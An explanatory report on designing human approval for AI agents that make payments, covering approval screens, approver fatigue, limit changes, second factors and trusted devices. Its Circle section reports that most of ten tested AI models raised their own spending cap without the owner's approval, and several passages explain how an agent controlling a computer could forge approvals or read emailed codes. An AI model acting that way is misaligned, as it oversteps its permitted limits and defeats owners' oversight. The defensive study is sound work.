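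Citibank required three people for such a payment. One contractor entered it, a second checked it and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed the "PRINCIPAL" field was enough. Flexcube then warned that funds would leave the bank, but didn't show how much. The staff expected such a warning because the interest was supposed to leave.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. The trial judge ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

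The approvers saw a screen full of settings and had to work out for themselves what the payment would do. If the last screen had shown "Total leaving the bank: about $900 million" next to "Interest due: $7.8 million", at least one of them would probably have stopped. The first figure is about 115 times the second, so a program could also have blocked the payment by comparing the two, without understanding the loan.

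The case also shows that a third approver can add little. All three people had the same mistaken belief about how the form worked, so their checks failed together.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The approvers' screen was easy to understand but showed false information. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

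The wallet needed signatures from several people, who thought they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The attackers had tampered with the outside wallet provider's web page that the approvers used. The page showed the routine transfer, but the data it passed on for signing gave the attackers control of the wallet. The approvers' signing devices didn't show this data in a form they could easily check.

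| | What the approvers saw | What they approved | Display rule it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | Settings that seemed to keep the principal in the bank | A payment of about $900 million | Show the total effect beside the expected amount |
| Bybit | A routine transfer | An instruction that handed over the wallet | Build the display from the data to be signed, on a device the attacker doesn't control |

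Neither rule would have worked in both cases. Showing the total wouldn't have helped Bybit, because the false page would have shown a false total. Showing an accurate copy of Flexcube's settings on a second device wouldn't have helped Citibank, because the staff misunderstood the settings.

Schrock calls this kind of deception the gravest risk in the protocol. For payments above a threshold, the draft requires the amount and payee to appear on a second screen that the company running the approval system does not control. It also requires the firm to specify the layout of high-value approval screens in the policy, so that nobody can quietly remove the payee's address. Even with these measures, a signature can't prove what the approver saw.

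As a further protection, the firm's signer accepts only a short list of payload types, so it would reject an instruction that changed who controlled the account, even if every approver had signed it.

### How people respond to repeated requests

Better screens don't help if the approver has stopped reading them. Developers of coding agents have recent figures on this problem, because their software often has to ask permission before running a command or editing a file.

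*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and started monitoring the work as a whole.

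Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them. The 93% approval rate therefore isn't evidence of carelessness. To measure how often people approve something they should have refused, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The images were equally hard in both cases, but people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

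This is a serious problem for payment approval, because a well-run firm should have very few bad payments. The comparison isn't exact, since approvers check amounts against records rather than search a picture. They may do better if the screen shows the conflicting numbers side by side.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because the software often warned about drug combinations the doctor had chosen deliberately.

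People do heed some warnings, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but less than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and fake websites. A rate as high as 70% is therefore not inevitable, and the firm can partly control it through the number and quality of the approval requests it sends.

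### Do explanations help the approver?

A good explanation from the agent may not help a tired approver. In a related study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation of the advice. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the joint results beyond those with advice alone.

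In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some of the 199 participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that asks its approvers which approval screen they prefer may choose a less effective one.

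Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made the answer to a difficult maze much easier to check. They made little difference when checking the explanation was about as hard as solving the maze.

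None of these studies tested people approving payments, but they suggest that an evidence memo's references to the order, delivery and invoice make a payment easier to check, because the software can fetch those records and highlight the numbers that matter. The memo's free text can make the payment sound reasonable without helping the approver check it.

The screen should therefore hide the agent's sentence until the approver has looked at the records. For a payment to a new payee, she could type the amount she thinks the firm owes, based on the order and delivery record, before the screen shows the amount requested. She would then notice if the two figures differed. This takes longer, so the firm can't do it for every payment.

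### How much time the reviews take

Consider a larger company whose agent makes 400 payments a day. If a proper review takes three minutes, the work depends on how many payments the rules escalate:

| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 30% | 120 | 6 hours |
| 100% | 400 | 20 hours |

One person can carefully review requests for an hour a day alongside other work. Six hours of reviews would take most of a working day, and the reviewer would be under strong pressure to spend only 30 seconds on each request.

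More escalations also make bad payments harder to spot. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad and the rules escalate all the bad ones. If the rules escalate 5% of all payments, one in every 50 reviews involves a bad payment. At 30%, it is one in every 300. If the approver behaves like the volunteers with the luggage images, she will miss more bad payments at the higher rate, and she will also have less time for each review.

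Requests may also arrive in bursts. With AESP's 30-minute deadline, one person can review ten requests before they expire, so if 20 arrive together, half will lapse. Wang describes an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, hoping the owner will start approving them without looking. The owner would have 36 seconds for each request, but reviewing all 50 properly would take two and a half hours.

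### If the person approves everything

If the owner approves every escalated request without looking, Wang points out, the system stops only what its rules block automatically. In symbols:

share of bad payments stopped = b + e × c

where b is the share that the rules refuse, e is the share they escalate, and c is the share of escalated bad payments that the person catches. Suppose the rules refuse 60% of bad payments, escalate 30% and miss 10%. An approver who catches 80% of what she sees raises the total from 60% to 84%. One who approves everything leaves it at 60%.

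AESP scores poorly on this measure. It never rejects a request outright, so b is zero unless the owner has frozen the agent. An owner who approves every request would have no protection.

The firm refuses payments above $25,000, but its daily and weekly limits cover only what the agent spends without human approval. A careless approver could still empty the $200,000 account with eight payments of $25,000, all on the same day if they went to known payees. The firm should also limit the total that one person can approve. With a limit of $50,000 in any 24 hours, emptying the account would take at least three days, and somebody else might notice.

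### Making approval more reliable

The most useful step is probably to escalate fewer payments. This need not increase the worst-case loss. If the firm raised its single-payment limit from $5,000 to $8,000, the agent could pay the $6,200 invoice by itself but still couldn't spend more than $10,000 in a day. Reviewers would no longer check payments between $5,000 and $8,000, but they would have more attention for the payments still escalated to them. Schrock similarly wants to reserve human approval for rare, high-risk actions and to handle volume with limits and lists.

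*Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining Anthropic's coding agent to permitted files and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A payment limit similarly reduces the need for human approval, since nobody has to review an action if the rules already keep its possible harm to an acceptable level.

Batching 20 requests into one sitting means fewer interruptions for the approver, but she still has to make 20 decisions. An "approve all" button would remove those decisions, and one false invoice could go through with 19 good ones. The screen can safely group requests, for example by supplier, as long as she answers each separately. Requests with new payees or unusual amounts should come first, while she is fresh.

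AESP does not limit how fast an agent can send requests, though Wang lists such a limit as future work. The firm could allow each agent ten open requests at a time, about as many as a person can review in half an hour. The engine would hold back any more and alert someone, because a sudden flood may mean that the agent is faulty or under attack. A manipulated agent could fill its ten places with bogus requests and delay payments to honest suppliers, but that would do much less harm than a tired approver letting a false payment through.

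Facts that the software fetches independently help most when they come from a source the agent can't influence. In the Revlon case, the useful fact was the interest due under Revlon's instructions, compared with the total about to leave the bank. For the firm, the useful facts are usually in the order and the delivery record. If the order is false, the approver will see false information however well the screen presents it.

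A second approver doubles the work, so the company with 120 escalations a day would need 12 hours of reviews. It makes more sense to use two approvers only for large payments and new payees, and to give them different jobs. One could check the records while the other phones the supplier, using a number from the signed contract. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. Both should see the same reason from the agent, which Schrock's draft requires so that a dishonest approval system can't show them different ones.

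The firm also needs to measure c, the share of bad payments that its approver catches. Schrock suggests looking at how long people take to sign and how often they refuse. If a review should take three minutes and most approvals arrive within five seconds, most requests are being approved without being properly read. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, since the rules may already have stopped the bad requests.

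Drills measure c more directly. With the approvers' consent, the firm can occasionally add a false request to the queue, perhaps with a changed address or an invoice for more boxes than arrived, and have the signer refuse it whatever the approver decides. If an approver catches 16 of 20 false requests, the best estimate of c is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Running those 20 drills would take ten weeks at two a week.

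## Changing the limits: second factors and who may approve

A firm whose approver is overloaded will eventually want to raise the agent's limits, which is more dangerous than approving any single payment. The firm loses at most $25,000 if the head of accounts approves one false invoice, but a bad limit change lets the agent keep making unreviewed payments until somebody notices. An attacker who expects to fool her only once would therefore gain more by requesting a higher limit than by requesting a payment.

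### AESP's eight classes of change

Wang's AESP sorts changes to an agent's policy into eight classes and sets the approval for each:

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| Raising any spending limit | Biometric |
| Widening the agent's scope | Biometric |
| Clearing the payee list | Biometric |
| Adding an address to the payee list | Review |
| Removing the restriction on hours | Review |
| Lowering the minimum balance | Review |
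| Switching off the review of first payments | Review |
| Extending the policy's expiry date | Review |

For a review, the owner confirms the change on her screen. For a biometric approval, she also uses her fingerprint or face on her phone. An agent's scope is the kind of business it may do. AESP ranks automatic payments at 1, negotiation at 2, commitments to other agents at 3 and everything at 10, and any change to a higher-ranked scope needs a biometric approval.

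Clearing the payee list gets the stricter treatment because an empty list lets the agent pay anybody. Adding one address needs only a review, which seems too lenient. An outside thief who got his own address onto the list could take $40,000 a week under the firm's limits, so the firm also requires a second factor to add an address.

The eight classes also have gaps. They include removing the permitted hours, but not widening them from 09:00–17:00 to 00:01–23:59. They also omit adding a blockchain or a type of operation. AESP would still need the owner's signature for these changes, but it might not warn her that they loosen the limits.

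Cedar's solver, which looks for any request that only the new rules allow, would be more reliable than a list of classes. But it only compares rules, so it would miss cases where a firm loosens its limits by changing the data the rules use.

### Loosening a limit without touching it

| Change | What the agent can now do alone |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a payee, or changes a known payee's address | Send up to $40,000 a week to the new address |
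| Someone resets the spending counter | Spend another $10,000 on the same day |
| Someone replaces the price feed, and the new one reports a tenth of the real price | Send ten times as much of that asset |
| Someone adds a permissive rule, in an engine where one matching rule is enough | Make any payment the new rule permits |
| Someone restores the engine from a backup | Spend again whatever it has spent since the backup |

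Restoring a backup can let an agent exceed its spending limit, which is easy to overlook because nobody thinks of a restore as a limit change. Suppose the agent spends $10,000 in the morning, the policy engine's disk fails at noon, and an administrator restores last night's copy. The engine now has no record of the morning's payments, so it allows another $10,000. A restored engine should rebuild its totals from the blockchain and the signer's list of unused signatures before it allows any payments.

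The list of approvers, their registered phones and the length of the delay are also part of the rules. Someone who can add an approver can use the new approver to loosen all the other rules. Changes to any of these therefore need at least as much approval as the largest rise in a limit.

### Tighten at once, loosen after a delay

If somebody lowers the daily limit to $2,000 by mistake, more invoices go to a person for approval and a supplier may be paid late. The firm could lose half its account by evening if somebody mistakenly raises the daily limit to $100,000 and the weekly limit with it. The firm should therefore let any of its three cancellers tighten a rule immediately with an ordinary login, but require a second factor and then a 48-hour wait to loosen one.

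The second factor stops someone who has stolen a password and acts over a long weekend, when a delay wouldn't help because nobody is watching the queue. The delay gives colleagues a chance to object when a genuine approver, who can pass the second factor, has made a mistake or believed a false story.

During the two-day wait for a change to the limits, a person can still approve individual payments of up to $25,000, so the business can pay urgent invoices. The agent just has to ask for approval more often until the change takes effect.

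Tightening can also do harm. An attacker with a stolen login could set every limit to zero, and staff facing the resulting backlog might approve a loosening without much thought. Staff may also hesitate to lower a limit as a precaution if restoring it takes two days. A temporary restriction solves most of this. For example, a canceller could set the limit to $2,000 until Monday. The old limit would then return without new approval, because the firm had already approved it.

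Some changes loosen the controls even though they look like tightening. Removing an approver makes theft easier if the only approver left is the attacker's accomplice. A change that lowers one limit and raises another also has to count as loosening.

### Raising the daily limit from $10,000 to $50,000

The firm expects to pay ten known suppliers $5,000 each on the same day before the holidays. Each payment is small enough for the agent to make alone, but together they exceed the $10,000 daily limit. The purchasing manager proposes raising that limit to $50,000.

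If the firm raised only the daily limit, the agent still couldn't make all ten payments, because the weekly limit would stop it at $40,000. It has to change both:

| Daily and weekly limits | Most the agent can spend alone in 24 hours | In 7 days | Shortest time to empty the $200,000 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 and $40,000 (now) | $10,000 | $40,000 | 31 days |
| $50,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 28 days |
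| $50,000 and $200,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 3 days |
| $50,000 and $60,000, for one week only | $50,000 | $60,000 | Over 3 weeks |

The third row multiplies both limits by five, which sounds consistent but would let an attacker empty the account in three days. The last row covers the same ten payments and adds only $20,000 to the most the firm could lose in a week. The firm chooses that one, and the change goes through these steps:

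1. On Monday morning, the purchasing manager files the change. The agent could have filed it too, but neither of them can put it into effect.
2. The policy engine compares the old and new rules, classes the change as a loosening and calculates the added exposure.
3. At 10:00, the head of accounts sees the old and new limits, the end date and the extra $20,000 on her phone, and approves with her fingerprint.
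4. The engine checks her signature, notifies the three cancellers and starts the 48-hour wait. The old limits still apply.
5. On Wednesday at 10:00, if nobody has cancelled, the engine checks that the rules are still the ones she saw and puts the new limits into effect.
6. A week later, the old limits return automatically.

The check in step 5 matters if a colleague has tightened something in the meantime. Suppose he cuts the weekly limit to $20,000 on Tuesday because of a suspicious invoice. Without the check, the change approved on Monday would silently undo his cut.

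The running totals don't reset when the old limits return. If the agent has spent $60,000 in the past seven days, it can't make any payment without approval until enough of those payments are more than a week old.

### Circle's emailed codes

Circle's agent wallets have a default limit of 100 USDC a month. To set other limits, the owner types a command, and Circle emails her a one-time code to confirm the change. To change a limit she has already set, she must first reset it to the default. According to Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, anyone logged in can read the limits without a code, but setting or resetting them requires one.

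Circle asks for a code whether a change tightens or loosens the rules, which slows down tightening a limit in an emergency. The documented procedure has no waiting period after the code is entered.

To add an address to the list of permitted addresses, the owner resets the rules for that blockchain and then re-enters those she wants to keep. Until she finishes, the old list apparently doesn't apply, although a limit set for all blockchains still would. The software would be safer if it replaced the old list with the new one in a single step.

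Circle calls the emailed code for changing a wallet's spending policies a "second" one because the owner has already used one to log in, for a session that lasts 28 days. Both codes go to the same inbox, so anyone who can read it can log in and change the policies. Circle therefore warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models with such a wallet, and most raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run.

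Circle added the warning after the researchers reported the problem in September 2026. The researchers consider the warning sensible, but point out that it relies on the owner to keep the agent out of the inbox, and that an agent might find another way in, such as a browser that is still logged in.

Circle advises the owner to enter the code herself, but the instructions for agents have the agent run the command, ask her for the code and pass it on. They also tell the agent to confirm the new limits with her first, though she has to trust it to enter the limits she agreed to.

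### Why the agent's computer can't prove an approval

Breckenridge and colleagues call human approval "inalienable" if the service that enforces the limits accepts a change only when a person has seen and approved that exact change, even if the agent has taken over the person's computer. They prove that approval cannot be inalienable if every message between the person and the service passes through that computer.

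```
No trusted device

  person <----> agent's computer <----> policy engine

With a trusted device

  person <----> agent's computer <----> policy engine
     ^                                        ^
     |                                        |
     +-----------> trusted device <-----------+
```

In the upper arrangement, the head of accounts approves by sending something through the computer, such as a click or a code. The computer has access to everything she receives, so it can generate the approval she would send and send it itself. The policy engine gets the same message whether she approved or not. A password doesn't help, because she has to type it on the same computer, which can store and reuse it.

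The assumption that the agent controls the whole computer is severe, and most agents have less control than that. Breckenridge and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that agents have already escaped from restricted environments. An agent may also need much less than full control. If the approval is a code sent by email, access to the inbox is enough.

### What a trusted device needs

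A separate device solves the problem only if it has a protected channel to the person and another to the service. A channel is protected if the agent either can't forge messages on it or can't read them.

The device could show the person "Daily limit: $10,000 to $50,000" on its own screen and sign the change when she presses a physical button, which the agent can't press. Or it could show her the change and a one-time code on a screen the agent can't read. She types the code into the computer, and the device signs only if the code and the change match. The computer can block the code but can't use it to approve a different change.

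The policy engine must verify that the approver's key is in her device. Otherwise, the agent could register its own key when the firm sets up the system. Many devices can provide an attestation, a statement signed with the manufacturer's key that a genuine device created the approver's key. The engine can check the signature on the attestation like any other.

The agent may still be able to delay or delete messages, so it could stop the firm from raising a limit, but it could not raise one itself.

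An approver who can copy the key might give it to the agent to avoid approving changes herself. The engine would then accept the agent's approvals as hers, and she could blame the agent for a change she had made. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method "strong" if it works even when the approver tries this, and "weak" if it works only when she is honest.

AESP would be weak at best by this standard, because the owner's keys seem to come from a recovery phrase, a list of words that she can copy. In Wang's browser version, the signer on the agent's computer receives that phrase when it starts. Someone who extracted the phrase could probably sign limit changes as well as payments.

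### From emailed codes to hardware wallets

| Method | Main weakness | Protection if the agent controls the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | The agent may be able to read it | None |
| Authenticator app | The code isn't tied to any particular change | None |
| Push approval on a phone | The service can't verify that the key is in a genuine phone | None |
| Security key without a screen | The approver can't see what she is signing | None |
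| Hardware wallet, key from a recovery phrase | The approver can copy the key | Weak |
| Hardware wallet, key that can't leave the device | It needs a purpose-built app | Strong |
| Countersign | It relies on the phone's operating system | Strong |

"None" here means no protection against an agent that controls the approver's computer. All these methods still hinder a stranger who has stolen only a password.

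An authenticator app such as Google Authenticator computes six-digit codes from a secret it shares with the service. Each code is valid for any request made in the same short period, so the agent could take a code the head of accounts typed for one change and use it for another. The computer also displays the secret as a QR code during set-up, and an agent that reads the QR code can compute all later codes.

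Push approval is closer to what the firm needs, because the phone can describe the change. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo, whose service lets other companies ask for approval of any action. They made favorable assumptions about several points they couldn't check, and assumed that the company using Duo had switched off the weaker alternatives. Duo still failed, because someone who reads the activation code on the computer can register a key that isn't in a genuine app. If a firm trusts Duo to prevent this and to report approvals honestly, Duo on Android could offer strong protection, but the firm would have no proof of it.

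Security keys are excellent against fake websites. Small keys without a screen, such as a YubiKey, also protect their secrets well and sign only when somebody touches them. But the approver relies on the computer to show her what she is approving, and it could show her an increase in the limit to $12,000 while sending the key an increase to $50,000.

Hardware wallets, which people use to store cryptocurrency keys, have their own screens and buttons. The comparison rates its Ledger models as strong for what the hardware could do with a special app and a key that stays in the device, not for the apps Ledger ships today. Most Ledger apps use keys derived from the recovery phrase, which gives only weak protection. The Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad that banks issue to their customers, is also strong.

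A wallet's screen helps only if it shows the change in a form people can read. The signers at Bybit had signing devices but couldn't easily check the data on them.

### Countersign and its limits

Countersign is the researchers' prototype, an app for Android phones and iPhones. The phone's secure hardware creates the approver's key, and Google or Apple attests that the app and key are genuine. To request approval, the service sends the app the exact text of the change. The app displays the text, the approver confirms with her fingerprint or face, and the phone signs the text she saw. The sensor reports directly to the secure hardware, so other software can't imitate her.

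The core took about 800 lines of code for the server and 150 for each app, which suggests that a wallet company could build something similar without much trouble. The protection has several limits, though:

- The operating system has to be honest. If an attacker has taken it over, he can show the approver one change and have the phone sign another. Android once let secure hardware draw the confirmation screen, which would have avoided this, but Google dropped the feature because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.
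- An iPhone can't prove to the service that nobody has removed Apple's restrictions. The service also has to rely on the app to enforce the fingerprint or face check, whereas on Android the hardware enforces it.
- The proof of the phone's condition goes out of date. On Android, the app gets a new one with each approval, but this can't reveal a takeover of the system's core since the phone last started. On an iPhone, the gap goes back to the day the approver registered.
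- Registration depends on Google's or Apple's servers, so an outage prevents new approvers from joining.

The proof that such a method works also assumes that signatures can't be forged and that the service is honest. For the firm, the second assumption means the agent mustn't be able to alter the policy engine.

The firm also has to link each phone to the right person, which it could do by registering the approvers' phones in person before it gives the agent access to anything. Even then, a signature shows that the approver saw the change and agreed to it, but not that she thought about it.

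### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

A secure device doesn't help if the wrong person may use it or nobody knows who the right person is. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a contract to buy or sell shares at a set price. Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs Pays $7 Million SEC Penalty For Erroneous Options Trades* (2015) attributes the error to a lack of controls over new software, which priced every order at $1.

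Goldman had automatic blocks that shut off outgoing orders when messages went out too fast. The blocks worked, but the SEC found that an employee lifted several of them. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), he worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market's opening.

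SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that he repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. It puts the potential loss at $500 million and the final loss at about $38 million. The difference is probably due to the many trades that exchanges later cancelled or repriced. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million to Settle SEC Charge* notes that Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the charge.

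The SEC also criticized Goldman for using much wider price checks before the market opened than during normal hours. It said checks like the normal ones would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. A firm reviewing its limits can easily miss a rule that loosens at certain times, because the daytime figures look fine.

When a limit suddenly stops many requests, either the limit is too low or something is wrong with the requests. The person at the screen often can't tell which within a few minutes, and the block gives him time to find out. Goldman's employee could remove the block on his own judgement, and he took his colleagues' silence as consent. At the packaging firm, the software should control who may lift a block, and the block should stay in place if nobody responds.

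A trading firm can't wait 48 hours to resume business after a false alarm, so it needs a faster procedure. A second person with written authority could inspect the blocked orders and release them without changing the limit.

### Two approvers

Two-person approval is a better use of time for limit changes than for routine payments. If the firm loosens its rules six times a year and each review takes ten minutes, a second approver adds an hour of work a year. With so few requests, fatigue is also much less of a problem. The firm could require approval from any two of three people, such as the head of accounts, a director and an outside accountant, so that changes can still be approved when one is on holiday.

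Ripple's *Policy examples* gives sample rules for institutions that hold digital assets. In one, two policy operators and two compliance staff must approve every change to a policy. This makes it difficult to loosen a policy inappropriately, but tightening one requires the same four approvals.

Another of Ripple's samples lets two system operators create users and change their roles. If a company adopted both this rule and the four-person rule as written, those two operators could apparently appoint four accomplices as policy operators and compliance staff, who could then approve anything. Ripple tells customers to check the samples against their own systems before using them.

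The two approvers also need to be independent in practice. If one administrator manages both phones remotely, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account may be able to interfere with both approvals.

A sole trader may have nobody else to approve a change. A second device kept in another place would protect against theft, but not against a convincing lie, so the two-day delay matters more. The owner could use it to phone the supplier or look at the change again with a clear head.

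### Lost phones and fallback routes

If the head of accounts loses her phone, the firm needs a way to register a new one. Whoever controls that process can approve limit changes, so it has to be as hard to abuse as the phone itself. Many services email a reset link to a user who has lost a phone. An agent with access to the inbox could use the link to register its own device and approve limit changes, even if the original phone was secure.

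Push-approval apps often have such fallbacks, including text-message codes and recovery from a backup. Breckenridge and colleagues accept them for ordinary logins, where letting honest users back in matters more, but not for approving what an agent may do.

Countersign doesn't yet have a recovery procedure. The approver can't copy her key, so she would have to register again, either to create a new key or to restore an encrypted copy held by a trusted party.

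The firm could handle a lost phone like this:

1. Any colleague can suspend the phone immediately, which is a form of tightening.
2. The agent carries on under the existing limits.
3. The other two approvers meet the head of accounts in person and approve her new phone with their own.
4. The registration waits 48 hours, and the engine notifies all the approvers. Any of them can cancel it.

A thief with one approver's phone might suspend the other two approvers. Nobody, including the thief, could then loosen the limits, because that requires a second approver. The firm could recover from this, or from a fire that destroys all three phones, with two registered hardware devices kept in separate safes. Somebody should test the devices once or twice a year to catch a flat battery or forgotten PIN before they are needed.

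If those fail too, the best remaining option is to meet in person. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a physical place, such as a bank branch, can serve as a trusted device. At the firm, two directors could go to the policy engine's machine with identity documents, register new devices and wait a week instead of 48 hours. This is slow, but the agent can keep paying supplier invoices within its existing limits.

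### Signed and numbered rules

The policy engine should store each set of rules as a numbered version and accept a new version only with the approvers' signatures. With two approvers, the temporary rise for the holidays might look like this:

```
version:      18
replaces:     17
rules hash:   sha256:3e1f...a920
24-hour cap:  $10,000 -> $50,000
7-day cap:    $40,000 -> $60,000
starts:       Wednesday 10:00
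ends:         Wednesday 10:00, one week later
signed by:    head of accounts, director
```

The signatures cover every line. Otherwise somebody could move the end date from next week to next year without touching the limits.

Similarly, in AESP the owner signs a certificate for each agent. The certificate contains a hash of the agent's policy, the largest amount the agent may spend alone and an expiry date. The signer rejects a policy whose hash doesn't match the one in the certificate.

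Old rules still have valid signatures, so checking signatures isn't enough. Suppose the firm cuts the daily limit from $10,000 to $5,000. An attacker who has kept a copy of the previous version could send it to the engine again, and its expiry date may not have passed. The engine therefore has to store the highest version number it has used and reject anything lower. It should keep that number somewhere a restored backup can't change it, or the backup would bring back the old rules along with the old totals.

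To return to earlier limits, the firm issues a new version with the old figures. If those figures are looser than the current ones, the new version needs the same two signatures and 48-hour wait as any other increase.
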